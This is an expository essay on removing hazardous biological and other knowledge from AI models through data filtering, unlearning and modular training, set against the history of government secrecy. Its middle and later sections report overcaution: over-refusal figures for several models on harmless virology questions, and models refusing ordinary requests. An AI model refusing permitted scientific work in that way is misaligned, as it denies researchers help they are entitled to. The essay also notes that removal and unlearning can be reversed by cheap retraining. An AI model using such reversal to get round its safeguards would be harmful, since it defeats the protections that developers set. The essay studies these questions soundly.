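Models that learn from protein sequences instead of words allow a more direct comparison of broad and narrow targets. Biologists use them to predict, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein working. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with different groups of proteins left out of the data. The widest group contained the proteins of all viruses and close relatives of those proteins elsewhere in nature. The next contained only the viral proteins, and the two narrowest were limited to viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, such as plants and animals, and viruses that infect humans.

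Even the broad filters hardly affected the models' performance on other proteins. In the largest models, which had 3 billion weights, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124. Most of the decline was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely changed. A broad filter can therefore leave some of the knowledge it was meant to remove. Retraining on the missing proteins also restored the lost performance at little cost.

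Broad removal caused little collateral loss here, partly because databases already record which organism each protein comes from, so filtering required little guesswork. The result also depends on what counts as harmless. Maiwald and colleagues treated all viral proteins as part of the target, including those of viruses that infect only bacteria. Some doctors use such viruses to treat infections, and a researcher in that field would consider losing this knowledge collateral loss, although the experiment was scored as if losing it were a success.

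### Filtering single words

If one sentence in an article about growing vegetables indoors mentions food poisoning, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article, but a finer filter can delete just a few words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the finer method with medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the related subject that the models should keep. Their models had up to 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities.

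The researchers labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder. This tool separates a language model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 features that responded to medicine, and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them responded very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that produced a weaker response, so that the filter would catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on all the training text would cost too much, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, which helps it distinguish medical viruses from computer viruses.

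Rathi and Radford trained models that either read medical tokens without learning to predict them or saw a blank marker in their place. They varied the share of tokens filtered, from 3 to 50 percent. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering did. The largest models trained with blanks did so badly on medical text that an unfiltered model could match them with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

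On exams, the largest models scored near chance in medicine, did slightly worse in biology and maintained their performance in other subjects. Models trained with document filtering did about as well in biology but also scored higher in medicine. Stricter settings reduced performance on everything, and even small increases in labelling errors made the filter much less effective.

Exam scores also did not capture one kind of collateral loss. When the researchers taught the models to decline medical questions, the model trained with document filtering declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions, while the model trained on text with blanks learned to distinguish the two well.

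Medicine is much easier to filter than hazardous biology. It is a large subject with plenty of labelled text, so false alarms are a smaller problem than in the example of 1,000 documents in a million. Token filtering should have an advantage when the target is rare and scattered through harmless documents, but only if the classifier can recognise it.

Subject may also be the wrong test for what to remove, since some text on a hazardous topic teaches a model little, and some text on other topics may teach it a lot. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each token contributed to what a model learned. In a test with questions about biological threats, filtering the tokens with the highest estimates raised the model's error measure by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. This suggests that the software can find the text that matters, but the figures don't measure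 how much harmless knowledge the model also lost.

### Unlearning

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model, which is very expensive, whereas unlearning modifies a finished one. Li and colleagues introduced the best-known unlearning method, now called RMU, with the WMDP benchmark in 2024. The developer uses collections of hazardous and ordinary text to adjust the model's weights so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activity, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activity as before. Li and colleagues reported a large fall in WMDP scores and little loss of general ability.

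Newer tests found more collateral loss, and the amount varied widely between models. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) measured retained knowledge by averaging scores in biology, virology and subjects outside science. RMU lowered the average from 79.7 to 72.7 percent on Qwen2.5-14B, but from 73.2 to 52.0 percent on Phi-4, another open-weight model of the same size. Lee, Han and Yun were comparing RMU with their own method, though they tuned RMU for each model.

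Without answer choices, the unlearned Qwen model got 91 percent of the hazardous questions wrong and refused almost none. Nearly 14 percent of its responses contained details that at least one automated judge considered usable for harm, so a wrong answer can still give away dangerous information.

Unlearning is also easier to reverse than filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took thirteen times as many tokens of medical text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method.

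*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) presents a method that tries to protect neighbouring knowledge directly. The method starts with pairs of hazardous and harmless questions that use similar vocabulary, such as how to attack a computer system and how to check that a repair to it works. The developer gives the model the harmless questions and records its internal activity as lists of numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then finds a small set of directions that account for most of that activity.

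Let *h* be one of these lists, and let *P* be an operation that removes the part of *h* lying in the protected directions. The developer applies the change in the weights, Δ*W*, only to what remains:

Δ*W* × *P* × *h*

If *h* lies entirely in the protected directions, *P* × *h* is zero and the change has no effect on that question. In the layers Ronchetti edited, the directions that captured 95 percent of the harmless activity took up only about 8 percent of the available dimensions, leaving about 92 percent for changes.

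One version of the method kept at least 99.6 percent accuracy on the matched harmless questions, but it did not remove very much hazardous knowledge. On the cybersecurity benchmark, the Gemma model's score fell from 41.1 to 39.1 percent and the Granite model's from 38.4 to 31.5. Guessing would score 25 percent, so Gemma lost only about an eighth of its advantage over guessing and Granite about half. The mathematical guarantee covers only harmless questions that resemble the ones the developer supplied, so somebody still has to decide which neighbouring knowledge to protect and write questions that represent it.

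### Training against a subject

A filter removes certain documents from a model's training data, but the model can still learn the same subject from other text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject, with medicine again as the stand-in. They removed the most medical documents, totaling 20 percent of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting text from the most medical quarter of the removed documents.

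The table shows their results for models with about 1 billion weights. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answers to exam questions, and each loss figure is the increase over an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text the model needed in retraining to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The researchers applied RMU to a model they had already trained on filtered documents.

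| Method | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss | Retraining text (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

DETER increased medical loss by about seven units for each unit of biology loss, compared with about four for RMU and three for either kind of filtering. DETER was much less selective in the smallest models, where its ratio was about four. Document filtering damaged biology the least in absolute terms, but mainly because it removed the least medical knowledge.

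Undoing DETER also took 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering. But that retraining used only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of the amount in the model's original training, so DETER's protection is strong only compared with that of document filtering.

Classifier mistakes could do more harm with DETER than with filtering. If a filter wrongly deletes a harmless document, the model may still learn the same facts from another one, whereas DETER may train the model against those facts. Glarou and Jaggi did not systematically vary the quality of their classifier, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also did not claim that their results for medicine would extend to hazardous subjects.

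### Marking instead of removing

Lee, Han and Yun argue that removal is often the wrong aim. Their method, Token Inoculation, keeps hazardous knowledge in the model but ties it to a special marker. They further trained finished models on biology papers with the marker placed before each hazardous sentence. They then taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The company never supplies the marker to public users, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions.

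The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B. The last column comes from a test without a choice of answers.

| Method | Hazardous biology score | Average retained score | Virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 34.3% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 29.5% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 24.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 21.7% |

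Scores can fall below 25 percent because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Ordinary refusal training blocked almost everything hazardous but also made the model refuse 97 of 166 multiple-choice questions on harmless virology, compared with 33 with the marker. The method worked less well on a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, whose average retained score fell from 71.9 to 56.2 percent.

Marking still requires choosing between a broad and a narrow target. Lee and colleagues marked about 40 percent of their collection of biology papers. They explain that a lower threshold would spread refusals to harmless material, while a higher one would leave hazardous material unmarked.

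They also found that models with more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, although the relationship was moderate. Rathi and Radford's model learned to refuse medical questions well even though it was trained without medical text, but it only had to distinguish medicine from everything else, which it could do by detecting unfamiliar words. It was much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model with no knowledge of virology can probably refuse the whole subject, but it may not be able to separate dangerous virology questions from harmless ones.

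Since the knowledge remains in the weights, marking suits only companies that keep their weights private. It can't replace removal for open-weight models.

### Knowledge from the prompt and from neighbouring science

A model can use information it never learned if a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. When the researchers added a method that disrupts a model's activity on hazardous subjects, the models failed even though the summaries contained the answers. However, no combination of defences withstood every attack.

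The danger is limited when a user must already have the right text, because the user could read it without the model. It is greater when a model can find documents itself and explain them. The same ability could also reduce the drawbacks of broad removal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model access to a restricted library only when the model is serving trusted researchers.

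It is harder to tell whether a model can rebuild missing knowledge from neighbouring science, but the protein models offer some evidence. Among models trained without viral proteins, the largest still made better predictions about mutations in viral proteins than the smallest. The improvement was about 36 percent of that seen in unfiltered models, with a wide uncertainty range of 13 to 60 percent. The filtered models must have learned something from other proteins that also applied to viruses.

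*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed a direct test for language models. Researchers would remove a known result, such as an equation in physics, along with anything that gives it away, and then see whether the model could derive it from more basic laws. If capable models often succeed, removing a narrow set of facts will protect less than it appears to. Developers could also remove the neighbouring science, but that would take away the knowledge that makes the model useful to biologists. The protein result is only a rough guide to how often models would rederive what was removed, because predicting the effect of a mutation is very different from working out a laboratory procedure.

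### What developers disclose

Developers of commercial language models say very little about their filters. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited public statements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that mentioned filtering harmful material from training text. None of the statements gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, how, or how well it had worked. Early in 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers used basic filtering for safety. Filtering therefore seems common, but outsiders can't calculate its collateral loss as they can for *Deep Ignorance*.

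Companies have reason to keep some of this information secret, since an exact list of deleted documents would help anyone who wanted the missing knowledge find it. For a similar reason, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text their filter had removed. But a company could publish the share of documents it deleted, its estimated rate of false alarms and the model's scores in neighbouring subjects such as virology without revealing much that is dangerous.

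Some developers of biological models have at least named the category they left out. Maiwald and colleagues note that Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, and that ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. ESM3-open's developers also reported that it became much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse with other proteins. A biologist can use that information to tell which tasks the model is likely to do badly and choose another tool for them.

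## What the secrecy record implies for AI removal targets

Removing knowledge from one AI model should do less harm to research than classifying it. A biologist whose model knows little about viral proteins can use another model or read the journals, while an engineer shut out of a classified program usually has neither option. No published study seems to have directly compared classification with removal from models. Researchers have measured a few of the relevant effects in models, but most of the parallels are inferences and may hold for only some arguments about secrecy.

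### Dangerous subjects and dangerous details

The Moynihan Commission found that officials often classified everything in an eligible category without asking whether disclosure would do damage. AI developers can easily make the same mistake, because software recognises a text's subject more easily than its danger. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used nuclear physics papers, some from the Energy Department's research repository, to test a method of isolating one subject inside a model. This was a sensible test, but the same collection would be a poor removal target because removing it would take away a great deal of harmless physics.

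In 1970 the Defense Science Board's task force advised the Pentagon to protect detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques and to leave most research open. The equivalent for a model would be to remove practical procedures for dangerous work and keep the general science. The task force was writing about weapons programs, so applying its advice to models is an inference, but some biosecurity researchers now hold a similar view. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort biology into three sets:

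- **The highest risks.** Developers should keep a very small body of knowledge out of training data and refuse general users who ask for it. One example is detailed guidance on evading the checks that companies make before they synthesise DNA.
- **Dual-use methods.** Verified scientists should have access to subjects such as general virus engineering, but other users should not.
- **Everything else.** Models should always answer questions about ordinary biology, including general questions about risky subjects.

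A narrow target is harder to implement than a broad one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by international experts, finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. This is only weak evidence against narrow targets, because a behaviour such as writing abusive text differs from a small body of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Both should also be true of the knowledge in a narrow target.

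A narrow list can also omit something important. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, and most answered every question on one theme in the highest-risk set. Even the four most cautious models made over 40 percent of their mistakes on that theme. The test measured refusals, but people choosing what to remove from a model could overlook a subject in the same way.

### A boundary drawn with official help

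AI developers can ask the government which information about nuclear weapons is dangerous. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. The classifier is meant to distinguish conversations with Anthropic's models about building nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests.

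The classifier screens conversations and leaves the model's knowledge in place, so it is not an example of removal. But it shows that officials can help a company draw a boundary based on danger instead of subject. The accuracy figure is a poor guide to how often the classifier would interrupt users, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a small error rate could produce many false alarms.

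The arrangement may be hard to copy in biology. The Energy Department and its predecessors have spent eighty years deciding which nuclear facts are sensitive, and they control much of the relevant information. No agency has a comparable record for virology, where scientists do most of their work in open laboratories and publish it. Even where an agency can help, the company will copy any categories that are too broad, and outsiders who cannot see the list of warning signs will be unable to point out the mistake.

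### Who bears the cost

Like an official who classifies documents, a developer who removes too much virology from a model bears only part of the resulting harm, because the developer doesn't have to do virology without the model's help. This should lead to removal targets that are too broad.

Officials lean towards giving too little access, but a company can lose customers if its model is no use to them, which may push developers the other way. Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions. Refusal rates for the risky ones ranged from 5.6 percent to 96.4 percent. These figures suggest that many developers lean towards giving too much access, although they measure refusals, and a company might behave differently when it chooses what to remove. The incentive to remove too much is probably strongest at a company that has few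 scientific customers and fears being blamed for an attack.

### Checking and revising the target

Companies rarely publish their removal targets, so virologists can't tell them when a category is too broad. A shared set of test questions partly solves this, because a company can report its model's scores without revealing what it deleted. But the people who write the questions also withhold information. For safety reasons, Marshall and colleagues do not name the theme that most models failed to refuse, so readers cannot judge whether it belongs in the highest-risk set.

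In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a public system for a closely related problem. It would sort new pathogen data into five levels. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The highest would cover data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than the natural strains. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review each decision by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists could appeal decisions to a neutral body.

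Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for subjective judgement. They criticise existing policy for asking scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their definitions of the four restricted levels use the same phrase, which is also close to the wording of the executive order. They acknowledge that the board would have to turn the definitions into specific lists of viruses, data types and quantities. Until it did, scientists would have much the same trouble as classifiers in judging what the definitions cover.

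Removal targets also need review dates. The Moynihan Commission found that some agencies did not update their classification guides regularly, and that guides sometimes ignored information that was already public. It wanted officials to ask at every stage of a document's life whether it still needed protection, what the public would gain from seeing it and what secrecy cost. A developer could ask the same questions before each new model, to avoid reusing an old word list just because it exists.

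In an emergency, the developer may not be able to wait for the next model. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Nobody can quickly restore missing knowledge to every copy of a model, but researchers could include the relevant papers with their questions, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use text that a user supplies.

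### Where the comparison fails

The Moynihan Commission's central claim was that agencies would protect their most important secrets better if they had fewer secrets. This probably does not apply to removing knowledge from an AI model. A guard or a clerk may stop taking a long list of rules seriously, but a filter applies every rule equally strictly. Nobody has to keep the removed knowledge secret either, so having more people know it does not raise the chance of a leak.

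The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained show no sign that a broad target weakens removal of the core. In models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter excluded about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest. It raised error on viral proteins about 1.6 times as much as the narrowest did and hardly changed error on other proteins. Part of the larger increase on viral proteins arose because the broadest filter removed more of the kinds of protein in the test.

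Broad removal could still weaken protection in two indirect ways, though neither has been measured. Experts have limited time to label examples for a classifier, and they may label fewer examples of the most dangerous work if they have to cover all of virology. Honest researchers also have a reason to retrain a model with large gaps and share the result, which anyone could then download. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring their largest model's performance on viral proteins would cost less than $80 in computing.

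The adversary is different too. The Defense Science Board's task force thought that secrecy worked best against friends and incompetents, and that neither was a serious threat. It was worried about the Soviet Union. AI developers worry a good deal about people with little training, whom a model might help to do something they could not do alone. If such people are the main danger, it matters much less that a capable rival could rediscover the information. But untrained people can also read the books and journals that remain open, so removal takes away only the model's help, such as finding the right passage and explaining it.

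### Rebuilding what was removed

One possible advantage of a broad target is that it may stop a model from working out the missing facts from neighbouring science. This resembles the argument that harmless pieces of information can combine into a harmful whole.

The best evidence comes from protein models, and it is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the data, the models became worse at predicting the proteins of those families but changed little on the others. Knowledge of one family apparently helped little with another. This favours a narrow target, because the removal worked even though the neighbouring families stayed in the data.

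In another test, they took the largest model they had trained without viral proteins and trained it further on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63 percent of the gap with the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, it closed 33 percent of the gap.

This recovery happened even with the broadest filter in the study. To prevent it, the researchers would have had to exclude many measurements of ordinary proteins, which are the main reason for having such a model. A broad target can make rebuilding harder, but if it is too broad, it destroys the model's usefulness before it removes the danger. No experiment seems to have tested this on a language model and a laboratory procedure.

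### Wide removal and its critics

O'Brien and colleagues make the strongest case for wide removal in open-weight models. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. They designed their filters to remove too much rather than too little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one attempt to retrain such a model would require about $50 of computing, but O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good text for it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They do not claim to know where the boundary should lie, and used an existing benchmark as their target because defining their own would have raised difficult questions about dual-use knowledge.

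Rathi and Radford add a practical reason to remove more. A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold at which it deletes text, which catches more of the dangerous material but also deletes more harmless text. They found that this approach could still work well if the developer had enough computing power for training.

Removing too much is also easier to correct than removing too little, because a developer can restore material in the next version but can't delete it from copies that people already have. As with declassification, this is a better reason to delay including a subject for a short time than to leave it out of one model after another.

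Lee and colleagues object that filtering permanently destroys material with legitimate uses, and that the facts behind vaccines can also help someone make a biological weapon. Marshall and colleagues share the worry about medicine, but they want developers to remove the small set of highest-risk material. Roland and colleagues make the same point about defence against computer attacks, which requires much of the knowledge attackers use. A hospital that cannot get a model's help with a weakness in its network is less safe, even if the model would also refuse a criminal.

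The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are mostly discussing different models. Lee and colleagues' method is meant for models whose weights stay private, while O'Brien and colleagues are mainly concerned with weights that anyone can change. A person could consistently support removing a wide range of material from an open-weight model and almost nothing from a model that runs only on its owner's computers.

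### Tiered access

Governments deal with the conflict between secrecy and use by giving some people clearances. By 2026 some AI companies similarly offered vetted users the same model with looser safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity work. The middle set in Marshall and colleagues' scheme depends on this kind of vetting, since a model would answer a verified virologist's question about laboratory methods but refuse the same question from anyone else.

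Changing a model's safeguards leaves its knowledge in place, but Roland and colleagues have tested a way to vary the knowledge itself. They added a small module to a language model for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. During training, text on a subject always updated that subject's module and only sometimes updated the rest of the model. The developer can then switch off any module before giving someone access. Four modules allow sixteen combinations, so a vaccine laboratory could get a model with virology but not nuclear physics, much as a person with a clearance may have access to one compartment and not another.

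In models with 800 million weights, this worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each of five sets of abilities, with a fifth of the training compute. It also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, models with a module switched off did as well on that module's subject as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtered models. Both methods therefore left a good deal of knowledge in place. Roland and colleagues also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, and nobody has shown that the method works in the largest commercial models.

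Tiered access brings back some of the problems of clearances. If 10,000 people have access and each has a 0.01 percent chance of misusing it in a year, the company should expect about one case a year. The company can close an account, whereas an agency can't make a former employee forget a secret. The company loses this advantage if it hands over the weights.

Vetting also takes time. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that some scientists find the decisions arbitrary. Small laboratories and people outside universities would probably find it hardest to qualify for access to a model. Quist's argument about unexpected discoveries also applies, since a scientist from another field cannot easily prove a need for virology before learning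 how it could help.

### Researchers whom models refuse

There seem to be no good public figures on how often models refuse requests from working scientists. The closest evidence comes from Marshall and colleagues' test, in which fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions, 144 of them harmless. Most models rarely refused harmless questions, but a few often did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or failed to answer about 24 percent of them and Claude Opus 4.7 about 21 percent. The mistakes were concentrated in questions about general or commonly known information on risky subjects, and Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

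These figures may understate the difficulty for virologists. Another 149 questions concerned dual-use methods that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to discuss. The test queried every model with a general user's access, so it counted refusals of these questions as correct. Many of those refusals would have hindered legitimate work by virologists without special access.

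Companies can sometimes make a model refuse dangerous requests more often without making it refuse more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the two riskier sets of questions rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Refusals are weak evidence about whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because a company can change them within weeks, whereas knowledge left out during training stays out until someone retrains the model.

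Refusal and removal also fail in different ways. A researcher who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere or complain. When Lee and colleagues asked open-ended virology questions, the model with ordinary refusal training declined 48 percent of them. The model treated with RMU declined none but gave more wrong answers than the original, which a researcher could mistake for right ones. Developers should therefore at least tell users which subjects they have removed.

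### One decision with two targets

Suppose a developer is deciding what to remove under the heading "transmissibility of human viruses". A narrow target would cover laboratory work on making viruses more transmissible than their natural strains. A broad target would cover all specialist research on viruses that infect humans, and would affect many more people, including those who develop vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests.

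This example assumes that a catastrophe does 1,000,000 units of damage. The table gives invented chances that someone causes one with the model's help, and the loss to legitimate users from each removal target.

| Target | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage | Cost to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 10 in 100,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Narrow | 4 in 100,000 | 40 | 2 | 42 |
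| Broad | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Either target is much better than removing nothing, and the narrow one is best. The broad target prevents 10 more units of expected damage than the narrow one, but users lose 18 more units.

Three changes could alter this result:

- **The model can rebuild the narrow target.** If this raises the chance of catastrophe under the narrow target from 4 to 6 in 100,000, the narrow total becomes 62 and the broad target is better, provided that it really does prevent rebuilding.
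- **Vetted users have another way to get the knowledge.** If this cuts the cost of both targets by 60 percent, the totals are 40.8 for the narrow target and 38 for the broad one. The broad target becomes slightly better, as long as the vetted users add very little risk.
- **Attackers can use a different model.** If four-fifths of the people whom removal would have stopped get the same help elsewhere, the narrow total is 90 and the broad total is 106. The broad target is then worse than removing nothing.

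The last possibility is realistic. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, gave substantive answers to 379 of Marshall and colleagues' 398 riskier questions, although the test did not check whether the answers were right. The starting risk is also very uncertain. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve beginners' overall performance in virology-related laboratory work. However, many participants in both groups failed to finish, and there were signs that the models helped with individual steps. Newer models may help more.

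Given so much uncertainty, a developer that keeps its weights private has good reason to choose the narrow target, because it can add safeguards later if the target proves too small. It could also let vetted scientists ask about the neighbouring methods. A developer of an open-weight model should test before release whether the model, with the narrow target removed, can reconstruct it from the remaining virology. If it can, or if there is no time to test, the broad target is the safer choice for that release. The developer should then set a date to repeat the test and restore whatever proves harmless in the next version.
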